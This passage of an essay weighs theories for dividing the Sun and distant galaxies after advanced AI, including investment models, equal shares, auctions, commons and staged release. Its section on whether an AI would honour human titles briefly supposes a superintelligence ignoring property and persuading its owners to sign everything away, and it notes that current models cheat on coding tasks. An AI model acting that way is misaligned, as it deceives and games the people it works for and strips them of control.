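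This is a serious argument, since people already rely on strangers whose values they don't share, such as the staff of a bank. But it holds only if cancelling humans' claims would alarm everyone else. A reader of Hanson's post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting lawfully to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal, and asked what grounds 10 billion humans would have to object. The reader added that a little hyperinflation could wipe out old savings without breaking any contract. AIs might also respect one another's property but not humans'. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, notes that governments have often taken the property of wealthy groups without political power while respecting everyone else's.

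Hanson's deterrent would be strongest if humans and AIs held the same kinds of shares in the same registers, because cancelling one group's holdings would then cast doubt on the other's. A separate legal category for human property would be easier to abolish.

### Open global investment

Carrying over today's wealth would look fairer if, before advanced AI arrived, more people owned shares in the companies building it. Nick Bostrom has proposed a model along these lines called open global investment. Private companies would develop the technology under ordinary corporate law, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies heavily. Bostrom sees this as a double veto, because a project would need approval from both the company and the government, while a state-run project would need only the government's.

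The model allows some taxes. Bostrom gives the example of an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above a trillion dollars, but thinks rates approaching 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with the model. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares on behalf of people without savings.

That last feature probably matters most. Any American with a little money can buy shares in large public companies, yet the poorer half owns only 1% of them. Timing matters too. Early investors could buy into the AI developer Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, but in 2025 it was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. The same sum would buy less than a hundredth as large a stake at the later price.

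Critics object that the proposal would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who they think made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against changing the rules afterwards to take their gains. Society could show its disapproval by praising them less.

### Whether an AI would honour human titles

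Many writers on AI think this discussion skips the hardest question, which is whether a superintelligence would respect property rights at all. Property has always depended on somebody's power to defend it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligence with its own aims would have no more reason to respect a share certificate than the Spanish had to respect Aztec ownership. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky comparing human property titles to a crayon note waved at the sea. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law could probably persuade its human owners to sign everything away.

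A friendly AI might not preserve existing titles either. If it gave equal weight to everyone's interests, it would have no obvious reason to care who happened to hold which shares when it became powerful. On this view, shareholders lose their claim to the galaxies whether the AI turns out badly or well.

The main reply is that there is a third possibility, an AI that does what its developer tells it to and obeys the law. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that companies and governments always have an interest in telling their AIs to follow them, and gain nothing by letting AIs redistribute wealth according to the AIs' own moral judgement. Alexander also thinks it would be hard for one executive to rewrite the instructions secretly, because engineers, shareholders and officials would all have reasons to object. Many of the people in charge are rich and like the present order, and they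 would have little time to design another.

Sceptics reply that present AI models sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite their instructions, which suggests that obedience learned in training may not hold when the stakes are much higher. They add that even if it does hold, an obedient AI gives power to whoever writes its instructions, and those would be a few executives and officials whom ordinary shareholders cannot influence. A defender of galaxy shares could say that a board needing a rule for dividing the gains might settle on shareholdings, because everyone can already look them up. That is possible, but shareholders would then own galaxies only because the board had chosen that rule.

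The reply about obedience also gives shareholders less support than they might hope. An AI that followed existing law would preserve companies, bank accounts and land titles, but it would also apply the Outer Space Treaty. Under most experts' reading of the treaty, shareholders would need new legislation before they could own a star, and legislators could attach conditions to it. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the newsletter writer Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI this capable still operating under 2025 property law, and expects ideas about property to change considerably if such abundance arrives.

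### Rewards that last for ever

People usually defend large fortunes by pointing to work and risk. Part of the argument from work is that people will stop working hard if they cannot keep what they earn. Trammell and Patel note that this loses its force under full automation, when production no longer depends on human effort. Taxes on capital would still discourage saving and so slow growth. Albrecht thinks this would lower wages during any period when firms still needed workers. Owners might also move their capital out of reach, and Trammell and Patel list outer space as one possible destination. Taxing natural resources avoids most of these problems, because owners cannot move a star to another jurisdiction or respond to the tax by producing fewer stars.

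The backward-looking argument for letting people keep their wealth is that they deserve what they have already earned. But the Singularity would multiply some savings far more than others for reasons unrelated to effort. Two people might save the same amount every month for thirty years, one paying off a house in Kansas City and the other buying shares in a chip maker. Trammell and Patel describe a cheap house as almost uniquely badly suited to profit from automation, so the first person might end up with a house and the second with several solar systems. The second person did choose a riskier investment, which may justify a larger return, but it is much harder to see how it justifies one that large.

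Risk is the better argument for rewarding AI investors, since they put up money they might have lost. But they didn't need an unlimited reward. OpenAI once capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised everything above that to a non-profit. It still found investors, though it has since dropped the cap. Making ownership permanent also adds little to the incentive to invest. For an investor who wants a 10% annual return and expects a steady income, income after the fiftieth year makes up less than 1% of the investment's present value. If the income is likely to grow by 7% a year, that share is about 25%, so ending ownership after 50 years would discourage some investment, but not most of it.

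If advanced AI could have caused a catastrophe, everyone alive bore that risk along with the investors, but almost nobody else agreed to it or received shares in return. Anyone who thinks bearing risk earns a reward should probably think the rest of the world has earned one too.

### The "permanent underclass"

Fear that the division of wealth will become permanent has produced a slogan in Silicon Valley, that people have only a few years left "to escape the permanent underclass" by getting rich. Alexander responds in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* that most futures end in either annihilation or plenty for everyone, and only a "tiny shoreline" between them ends with a few oligarchs owning everything. He argues that ordinary people would be fine even then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so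 the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander thinks people who believe these years are decisive should spend them on something future historians will admire. His example is St Veronica, whom Christians still remember for handing Jesus a cloth.

A donor who owned one galaxy the size of the Milky Way and kept a pledge to give away a tenth of it could make everyone on Earth extremely rich. A tenth of such a galaxy is about 40 billion stars, or more than four for each of nine billion people. A later section considers whether that would be enough if others had thousands of times more.

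The reply is weaker on security, because nobody can enforce such a pledge and the people waiting for their moons would have nothing to bargain with if the donor changed his mind. Mowshowitz accepts that a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort, and he would happily live in such a world while other people owned galaxies. But he thinks people without capital would depend on charity from a government or a billionaire, because they would no longer have work to withhold.

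## Equal shares for every person

A person who owned part of the Sun by right would not have to rely on a billionaire keeping a pledge. The argument for giving everyone such a share is that nobody made the stars or has a prior claim to them, so each person's claim is as good as anyone else's. By this argument, anyone who takes more than an equal share owes something to the people who took less.

Many who argue this way are left-libertarians, who agree with Nozick that people own themselves and what they make. They disagree with him about things nobody made, which they think no one may take without compensating everyone else.

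### From farmland to a global fund

Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, gave an early version of the argument in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He held that the uncultivated earth belonged to everyone in common. Farmers had made the land far more productive, and Paine saw no way to separate their improvements from the ground underneath, so he concluded that they should keep their fields and pay the community a "ground-rent". He wanted to collect it through a tax of at least 10% on inheritances, and to pay every person £15 at 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich people would get the money too, since Paine saw it as compensation for an inheritance they had also lost.

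Henry George, an American journalist and economist, argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that landowners in a growing city get richer without doing anything, because the people around them make the land valuable. He proposed to tax away the rental value of bare land and abolish all other taxes. Owners would keep their titles and everything they had built or grown.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner extended the idea to the whole world in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). In Steiner's theory, anyone who holds a natural resource owes its unimproved value to a global fund, and everyone has an equal claim on that fund. Steiner also thinks that dead people have no rights, so their property becomes unowned again and nobody could leave a galaxy to their children.

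Under George's and Steiner's views, the owner of the self-copying machines would keep the machines, the mirrors and the profit from running them well. The owner would pay everyone else for the raw asteroid and the sunlight, at the price others would have offered.

### Objections to each premise

Nobody made the stars, but the economist Israel Kirzner argued in *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* (1989) that a resource nobody has noticed might as well not exist, so its discoverer in a sense creates it. That argument has some force for a seam of platinum inside an asteroid, where somebody paid to look, but none for the Sun, which nobody had to discover.

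George's method deals with much of what remains, because it charges only for the bare resource. Suppose a collector earns $100 a year and costs $30 a year to build and run, including a normal profit. Rival firms would pay up to $70 a year for the light it catches. That $70 is the rent, the part of the earnings due to the sunlight, which nobody made. But while there is more sunlight than anyone can use, rivals would pay nothing for it, so there is no rent to share.

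The premise that nobody has a prior claim is much harder to defend on Earth than in a distant, uninhabited galaxy. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, criticising George's followers in *For a New Liberty* (1973), could not see why a newborn Pakistani baby should own a fraction of an Iowa field that someone had just turned into a wheat farm. The example is persuasive because the farmer has already done the work. Almost nobody has done any work on the asteroids yet, so almost nobody can object as the farmer could. That will change once companies have launched collectors and savers have bought shares on the understanding that sunlight is free. The case for equal claims is probably strongest before then.

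The step from these premises to equal claims is the weakest part of the argument. If nobody has a special claim to the stars, perhaps nobody has any claim to them. Nobody has a special claim to the wind, and few people conclude that each person should get an equal share of it. Left-libertarians need the further premise that anyone who shuts others out of something they could have used owes them compensation. This is persuasive for the Sun, because one firm's collectors can leave less light for everybody else's. It is less persuasive for a galaxy two billion light years away that a retired teacher would never have tried to reach. A left-libertarian could reply that the teacher could reach it with the right machines, and that she lacks them only because of how people had already divided wealth.

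People can have equal claims without receiving equal amounts. The left-libertarian Michael Otsuka argues in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) for shares that give people an equal opportunity for well-being, so a person with a severe disability would receive more. Others would give everyone an equal vote over all space resources, which is closer to holding them in common.

### Dworkin's auction

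Equal shares are easy to define for something uniform, like watts of sunlight, but an asteroid, a close orbit around the Sun and a distant galaxy have no common unit. In *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin worked out a way to divide unlike things equally.

Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people on a rich, uninhabited island. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody values except as money. An auctioneer lists everything on the island and proposes a price for each item, then raises the price if several people would buy the item and lowers it if nobody would. Anyone may ask the auctioneer to split an item into smaller lots. This continues until each lot has exactly one buyer, and anyone still unhappy may ask to run the whole auction again.

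The result passes Dworkin's envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Anyone who did could have bought that bundle instead, since everyone had the same money to spend.

An auction lets people with equal shares choose different mixes of resources. For example, three people each have 100 tokens to bid on 30 units of sunlight and 15 galaxies. Anna wants to stay near Earth and spends 90 tokens on sunlight and 10 on galaxies. Ben spends 50 on each. Chen cares most about distant descendants and spends 10 on sunlight and 90 on galaxies. Together they spend 150 tokens on each resource, so a unit of sunlight costs 5 tokens and a galaxy costs 10.

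| Person | Equal split | After the auction | Gain by the person's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 sunlight, 5 galaxies | 18 sunlight, 1 galaxy | 44% |
| Ben | 10 sunlight, 5 galaxies | 10 sunlight, 5 galaxies | None |
| Chen | 10 sunlight, 5 galaxies | 2 sunlight, 9 galaxies | 44% |

The last column uses the standard formula for people who always spend fixed fractions of their money. For example, Anna's score is sunlight^0.9 × galaxies^0.1. Every bundle in the third column costs 100 tokens, so Anna could have bought Chen's bundle but chose her own.

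Dworkin's hardest problem was what happens after the auction, when talented and healthy people get ahead of the others. He suggested taxes modelled on the insurance people would have bought if they hadn't known their own talents. This problem would shrink if machines did all the work, because talent would no longer bring in much income. But bidders for galaxies, unlike the people on the island, would arrive already owning shares, land and money. If they could bid with those as well as with their tokens, someone who owned a large part of an AI company would outbid Anna and Chen for everything they wanted, and the envy test would fail.

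The auction also assumes that bidders know what they are buying. A shipwrecked person can taste the berries, but nobody today knows what it would be like to live in a galaxy's worth of settlements, or whether they will still want to in a thousand years.

### Renting out the Sun

*Splitting the Sun Equally* starts with the easier case, sunlight. Its author got the idea from a podcast of January 2026, probably an interview with MacAskill. When someone's solar panels collect more than their own slice of the Sun's output, the rent would work roughly like this:

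1. Every owner has already posted a price for their slice.
2. The state matches the collector with the cheapest slice still available and sends a bill, which in the author's example is $283.
3. The collector has 30 days to pay, partly because messages between the outer planets take hours, and the money goes to the slice's owner.

If the $283 is a monthly rent, it comes to about $3,400 a year for far more power than all of humanity uses now. The figure is illustrative, and the real price would depend almost entirely on how crowded the Sun was.

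If companies were renting a tenth of the Sun's output, they would need 900 million slices. The owners of the other 8.1 billion would have nothing to lose by asking for less, so the price would fall close to zero. It would rise only when companies wanted nearly all the slices. If energy use doubled every six months, companies would go from using a tenth of the Sun's output to all of it in about 20 months. The scheme would therefore pay people almost nothing during the long period when machines were replacing workers, then suddenly pay them a great deal.

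The author worries that legal obstacles would slow the first solar companies, even though a firm that collected 1% of the Sun's unused light would make things cheaper for everyone. The near-zero price partly addresses this worry, since the early companies would face little more than paperwork. But it would not help if owners joined together to hold out for a higher price.

The author admits several faults besides the need for a single government. A wattage entitlement does not settle who may use the closest orbits, where collectors cast shadows on those further out. It also does not protect the light that reaches Earth, so the author suggests heavy fees for shading an inhabited planet. If owners could choose their tenants, solar companies might hire only people who rented them a slice at a discount. And if copies of a mind counted as persons, someone could copy themselves to collect more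 shares. But solar panels are hard to hide, which the author thinks would make fraud difficult.

One reader proposed letting people commit their slices directly to projects, such as a colony at Alpha Centauri, because no individual could use so much power. Projects would not have to raise money to pay rent, but the reader concedes that the proposal would lose the advantages of a market. A popular project, for example, might get far more power than it could use.

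The closest existing scheme is in Alaska. A 1976 amendment to the state's constitution set aside at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals for a permanent fund. The fund has helped to pay every eligible resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The largest was $3,284 in 2022. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first before adjusting for inflation.

Alaska pools the money and divides it, so residents don't undercut each other as they would if each owned a separate share. People there had to defend the choice to pay everyone equally. The state first planned to pay $50 for each year a person had lived there since statehood in 1959, which would have given the longest-term residents $1,050 and newcomers $50. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Someone could similarly argue that people whose families paid for the rockets should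 get a larger share of space.

The Alaskan payment is less secure than property. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's money, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that legislators must approve the dividend every year. Residents own no share of the fund that they could sell, and they lose the dividend if they move away. *Splitting the Sun Equally* would give each owner something closer to legal title.

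### How *AI 2040* divides the galaxies

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that considers how to divide space beyond the Sun. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The division of space is covered in an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main text because they feared that a discussion of what type of auction should determine who gets how many galaxies would put off Washington policymakers.

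In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, delegates negotiate a cosmic treaty with help from superintelligent advisers. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, everyone receives tickets worth, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. A critic of the epilogue adds that people may sell their claims for assets on Earth, that a tenth of the resources would go to people who behaved altruistically, and that the supplement discusses releasing resources in stages. Forethought quotes the supplement's suggestion that, to enforce the division, every probe sent to another star might have to carry a superintelligence that stops the colonists from seizing what belongs to others.

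Settling the rule early has one advantage, according to the supplement. If people expect to divide the future according to bargaining power, they will spend the decisive years improving their positions when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. An equal rule that everyone believed in would remove that motive. The critic thinks the epilogue undoes this advantage, because people who expect wealth to buy galaxies have the same reason as before to get rich quickly. The critic also doubts the reward for altruists because it seems easy to game. It does look hard to run, since everyone would learn which behaviour the judges counted as altruistic.

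Other readers objected to the idea of equal shares itself. One was unhappy about handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replied that the scenario forbids slavery and torture, that the obvious alternative is a fight over whose values win, and that religious wars mostly ended when people agreed to tolerate one another. This reply is strong but incomplete. Those truces worked among neighbours who could leave or change their minds, and a third reader noted that settlers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed for ever. The rules against slavery and torture also need definitions, which the supplement says advanced AI might have to help find.

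One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario asked why the delegates didn't have their AIs work out all of moral philosophy before negotiating. One of the scenario's authors replied that handing such questions to the AIs was basically right, and that the epilogue was meant to show concretely what an answer might look like.

### Whether holders should be able to sell

The critic says the epilogue begins with equal shares and ends with the rich owning most of the galaxies, because people can trade their claims. The critic would forbid all transfers, including indirect ones such as pledging a share as collateral or leasing it for a thousand years, partly because space resources may determine how long people live. The law already makes some rights inalienable. People in the United States can't sell their kidneys or sign away their Social Security benefits.

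The case for trade is that people want different things. Someone who wants a comfortable life may care little about owning even one galaxy, while someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible may value the thousandth as much as the first. If the first person sells to the second, both get more of what they want, as Anna and Chen do in the auction. A ban on sales would leave Anna with five galaxies she hardly cares about. It would also treat adults as unable to judge their own interests, and the supplement describes even a waiting period before sales as somewhat paternalistic.

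The price matters a great deal. The world's investable assets came to about $260 trillion in early 2026, or $26,000 for each of ten billion people. If buyers spent a tenth of those assets to buy the shares of nine people in ten, each seller would get about $2,900 for two galaxies. The reader who described the tickets doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of holders. That may be right if holders know what they have, but the critic cites Russia as an example of what happens when they don't.

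In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into investment funds, or sell them. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that each would one day be worth two Volga cars. Nearly 150 million people collected one, but during most of the programme a voucher sold for between $4 and $20. By mid-1994 the government had privatised about 15,000 medium and large firms. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who advised on the programme, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that all of Russian industry was worth under $12 billion at the voucher auction prices. The gas company Gazprom was worth roughly $250 million at those prices and about $40 billion on the stock market in 1997.

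Ten years after Russia's voucher privatisation began, 22 owners or groups of partners controlled about 40% of the industry that Guriev and Rachinsky studied in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005).

Tradable vouchers, which the critic blames, explain only part of what happened in Russia. In most firms, workers and managers bought 51% of the shares on favourable terms, so vouchers covered only a minority of the typical company. Some of the largest fortunes came from the loans-for-shares deals of 1995, in which banks lent money to the government against shares in state companies and then ran the auctions at which they bought those shares. In one of these deals, 45% of the oil company Yukos sold for $159 million. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped these deals. The low prices also reflected risk, since courts did little to protect small shareholders.

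Russians had reasons to sell that people in *AI 2040* would not have. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which destroyed most families' savings. In the scenario, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, so few people would need to sell a galaxy to buy food. They might still sell because they did not know what it was worth, or because an AI working for the buyer was very persuasive.

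Czechoslovakia's version was closer to Dworkin's auction. In 1992 adults could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about a week's wages and bid for shares in some 1,500 firms. Over five rounds, officials raised the prices of firms that attracted too many bids and cut the prices of those that attracted too few. Nobody could sell their points, but control still became concentrated. Most people had no way to judge 1,500 companies, and they handed about 70% of the points to investment funds. One group of funds promised to pay back ten times people's money, and a Czech court later tried its founder, Viktor Kožený, in his absence and convicted him of fraud. Owners of galaxies would also have to let someone else manage what they owned.

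American history provides a harsher test of both a waiting period and a permanent ban on sales. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided Native American reservations into individual plots and held each in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell. Congress later allowed earlier sales. By 1934, individual owners had lost about 27 million acres, roughly two-thirds of the land they had received, through sales and unpaid taxes. Congress then extended the trust on the remaining plots indefinitely. Heirs inherited smaller and smaller fractions, which they couldn't easily sell to one another. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot that had 439 owners, brought in $1,080 a year and cost the government about $17,560 a year to administer.

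Inalienable shares of the Sun could avoid that outcome if each share ended with its holder's life, as Steiner would prefer, or if holders could rent shares out for limited terms. A 50-year lease would give holders most of the benefit of selling, since steady rent after the first 50 years adds little to a share's price, and they would get the share back when the lease ended. A holder who spent the money unwisely would be poor for decades instead of forever. Nobody could build a permanent monopoly unless holders kept renewing their leases.

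Leases of this length would not work for galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light years away, so a 50-year lease would run out before the tenant's probe had covered a ten-thousandth of the distance. A lease long enough to be useful would amount to a sale. To keep galaxies inalienable, a common enforcer would have to recognise disguised sales, such as a promise to run one's own galaxy exactly as a friend wishes, including in places from which no signal can ever return.

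## Holding resources in common and dividing them later

Equal shares would settle who gets what before anyone has seen most of the resources in space. Some writers would leave them undivided for now, and they make two separate claims. One is that the resources belong to humanity as a whole. The other is that nobody should fix the final rule soon, whatever it turns out to be. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks resources should go to whoever claims them first might still want a fifty-year pause so that lawyers can write good rules, and someone who favors collective ownership might want a world authority to start leasing asteroids right away.

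### Two kinds of collective ownership

In *Original Ownership of the Earth*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2008) argues on secular grounds that the Earth belongs to humankind collectively. People need its resources to survive, and since nobody made them, nobody has a prior claim. Left-libertarians conclude from similar premises that people are entitled to equal shares, but Risse does not draw that conclusion.

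People can own a thing collectively in at least two ways. Under joint ownership they manage it together, like two people who own a house and must both agree before either knocks down a wall. Under common ownership each may use it without asking, like villagers with a shared green, as long as the others still can too. Risse defends a version of common ownership that gives everyone an equal opportunity to meet their basic needs from the Earth's resources. In *Who Should Shoulder the Burden?*, Risse applies this view to climate change, concludes that it does not support an equal right to emit for each person, and prefers to charge polluters and countries that can afford to pay.

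This kind of ownership gives people little claim to the stars. Each person's share of the sunlight Earth intercepts is about 9,000 times the energy the average person now uses, so people don't require a galaxy to meet their basic needs. It would keep people without wages from being shut out of Earth's own energy, though even there it may be more a limit on whatever property rules people adopt than a form of ownership.

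Joint ownership gives people bargaining power because each owner can veto any use of the resource. Cohen imagined two people, Able and Infirm, who jointly own all the land. Only Able can farm it, but Able needs Infirm's permission, so Infirm can bargain for a good part of the crop. People whose labour has lost its value after the Singularity would be in Infirm's position, and a veto over use of the Sun would let them bargain too. But if nine billion people each had a veto, no one could use anything, which was Locke's objection to requiring universal consent. In practice the joint owners would have to vote or appoint managers, and the value of their claim would depend on how well that arrangement worked.

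### Why the space powers rejected "common heritage"

The Moon Agreement of 1979 includes a form of joint ownership. Article 11 declares the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", and the agreement also covers the other bodies in the solar system, except Earth. Nobody may own minerals still in the ground. When mining is "about to become feasible", the parties must set up an international regime to manage it and, among other purposes, share the benefits equitably. O'Brien argues in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* that "common heritage" has no legal force beyond whatever regime the parties write.

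Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a report from a left-wing British think tank, describes how the agreement failed. Developing countries had pressed for it as part of a wider effort to reform the world economy. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build space colonies, campaigned against it and helped keep the United States out in 1980. The other spacefaring powers also stayed out. Only 17 countries belonged in 2025, after Saudi Arabia had left. A 2020 American executive order states that the United States does not see space as a global commons.

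Opponents were thinking of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose original text created the Enterprise, an internationally owned mining company that would share its proceeds with poorer countries. Firms feared that a similar body in space would take part of what they extracted and make them hand over their technology. The L5 Society objected that settlers could neither own land nor govern themselves.

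O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, thinks a supplementary agreement could answer these objections, as one did for the seabed in 1994. The 1994 agreement let poorer countries buy mining technology on commercial terms and gave a 15-member committee, which decides by consensus, control over proposals on fees. It won over many countries, and more than 150 have now joined the convention, but the United States, whose absence would matter most in space, has not. In 2012, 34 senators, enough to block ratification, said they would vote against it. In 2025 a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied to the American government for permission to mine the international seabed without the approval of the authority the convention set up.

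The Moon Agreement's plan to wait until mining is "about to become feasible" before setting up a regime made sense in 1979, when governments expected decades of warning. Governments took nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention and another twelve to bring it into force. If AI makes space industry practical within a few years, a regime that takes that long to set up will come into force after mining has begun.

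### Ostrom's conditions at a distance

Critics of common ownership often cite the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow. The economist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided this. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

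Ostrom studied common-pool resources, where it is hard to keep people out and one person's use leaves less for others. O'Brien puts lunar ice and good locations for habitats in this category, but treats sunlight in space as something nobody can use up. That is true for a few satellites but stops being true as a swarm of collectors encloses the Sun.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting commons tended to meet. The table covers whether users of space could meet them.

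| Ostrom's condition | Around the Sun | Between galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | Feasible, since collectors have known orbits | Nobody could keep a list of users |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Feasible | Settlers can write their own |
| Users help to change the rules | Feasible, with delays of hours | One round of voting takes millions of years |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Feasible, since collectors are hard to hide | News arrives millions of years late |
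| Penalties that start small and grow | Feasible if someone is strong enough | Penalties come far too late |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Feasible | Only within a galaxy |
| Outside governments let users organise | Depends on governments on Earth | No outsider is close enough to interfere |
| Small groups nested inside larger ones | Feasible | The largest group cannot act |

The middle column is optimistic. Ostrom's communities had between 50 and 15,000 members who depended heavily on the resource, while the Sun would have billions of owners and perhaps a handful of companies able to use it. O'Brien argues that states could enforce a treaty on one another without a central agency, and cites Svalbard, the Arctic archipelago where a 1920 treaty gives citizens of every party access to the resources. But Norway governs and polices Svalbard, and nobody has that role in space.

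Nearby stars are an intermediate case. Sending a message to the nearest one and getting a reply takes over eight years, not much longer than some treaty negotiations. Across the Milky Way, it would take up to 200,000 years. Between galaxies, only conditions that settlers can meet by themselves would last, so a shared commons would break up into separate ones.

That may do less harm than it seems, because settlers who burn their own galaxy's stars take nothing from their neighbours. The conflict is over who gets each galaxy, and people can settle that together while everyone still lives around one star.

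### The case for waiting

MacAskill's essay for Forethought recommends delaying large-scale mining and settlement, because people do not yet know enough to choose well and the first division may be permanent. Governments could ban owning more than a set quantity of space resources, or require many countries to approve each claim. They could also agree now on rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

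That threshold is closer than it sounds. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, put the space economy at about $300 billion, roughly 0.4% of world output at the time. Most of it was satellites and services on Earth, so ordinary growth in broadcasting or navigation could trigger a rule meant for asteroid miners. A threshold based on the mass extracted, or the sunlight collected beyond Earth's orbit, would fit the purpose better.

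MacAskill also suggests that any new space law should require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or makes claims there. Few people would object while such travel still looks like science fiction. The clause would cost today's companies nothing, and it would give later negotiators a default to start from.

Others would wait for a condition to be met instead of setting a date. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, in *The Case Against the Stars* (2026), opposes any effectively irreversible step, such as launching self-copying probes, until people can demonstrate robust safeguards against suffering. Forethought, in its proposal for an AI guardian on every probe, raises a more practical reason to wait. If technology has nearly stopped improving before the probes leave, their designers will know which dangers to guard against.

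The wait might be short. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* argues that people working with AI might make more progress on such questions in a few years than humans alone would in 1,000. This is plausible for research, but the public would still have to understand and accept the results, and faster computers would not help much with that. People may also keep disagreeing no matter how long they think. A pause with no end date would then become a permanent ban, so its supporters need to say what would end it.

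### Agreements that expire

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years or after computers have done a set amount of work. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson's September 1789 letter to James Madison, where he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", who may use it but may not load their successors with debts.

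Jefferson worked out how long a law could rightly last. Using a French mortality table, he imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born each year and die at the ages it lists. This society always has 348,417 people over 21, and half of those alive at any time will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Rounding up, Jefferson concluded that after 19 years most of the adults who made a law are dead, and enforcing it is "an act of force and not of right".

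Jefferson argued that laws should expire even though the living can repeal any they dislike, because repeal is much harder than expiry. He pointed out that representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures and bribery corrupts them. A time limit puts the burden on the people who want to keep a law. Time limits matter even more for space resources, because the owners who gained most from a bad rule would also have the most to spend on defending it.

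According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison objected that the living owe a debt for improvements made by the dead that still benefit them. He also warned that property would lose value as each deadline approached and that the uncertainty would favour the shrewdest people. A company would be unlikely to build a collector meant to last a century if it might lose its right to the orbit in year 19. Renewable terms of about fifty years would meet much of this objection, but only for projects near the Sun.

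Jefferson's calculation also depends on people dying. If medicine ended ageing and each person had a one in 2,000 chance of dying in any year, half the adults who made a law would still be alive nearly 1,400 years later. A fixed term in calendar years avoids this problem, but it needs another justification, such as the chance that people were mistaken.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives a working example. Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT,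 the American company that had run the system.

The United States gave up control partly because it wanted allies for the Cold War, and partly because little was at risk. Five years of running satellites did not let it outgrow every other country, but five years of mining Mercury might. Temporary rules for space are therefore safe only if they forbid the steps that would make them permanent, and a ban on self-copying machines beyond Earth orbit would matter more than the voting shares.

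### Releasing space in stages

People could divide resources a little at a time instead of waiting and then dividing everything. The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests distributing a tenth of space resources at once, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. The critique of the epilogue would allocate everything within 1,000 light years first, then assign each further shell of 1,000 light years through some later competition or civic process. Both approaches would let people correct mistakes between rounds and give those who missed out at the start less reason to panic.

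If each wait in the first schedule were ten times the one before, the eighth tenth of the resources would be divided after 100 million years and the last after ten billion. By then, most of the galaxies the last tenth was meant to cover would be out of reach, so the waits would have to stop growing after the first few rounds.

The shells have the opposite problem because the first one is tiny. It contains something like ten million stars, or one for every 900 people, out of at least 10²¹ within reach. Andromeda is in about the 2,500th shell. At one round a year, it would be allocated after about 2,500 years, a delay that adds only a tenth of a percent to a journey of at least 2.5 million years. Almost everything would stay undecided for a very long time, while almost no resources would be lost.

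However, what people receive in the first round could determine what they get in later ones. Someone who turned an early share into vast computing power would have better advisers, more money and perhaps more descendants to vote. The critic accepts that the scheme would need adjustments to keep later rounds fair, but thinks designers can solve this. They could distribute later rounds by lottery or in equal amounts, so that being powerful would bring less advantage. Staged release therefore fits well with equal shares, since a competitive version would tend to reward the early winners again.

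### Leaving parts untouched

Elvis and Milligan propose a different kind of reserve. They argue that while economic growth remains exponential, people should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. The limit covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets but not the Sun, and it is a single limit for all of humanity, including future generations.

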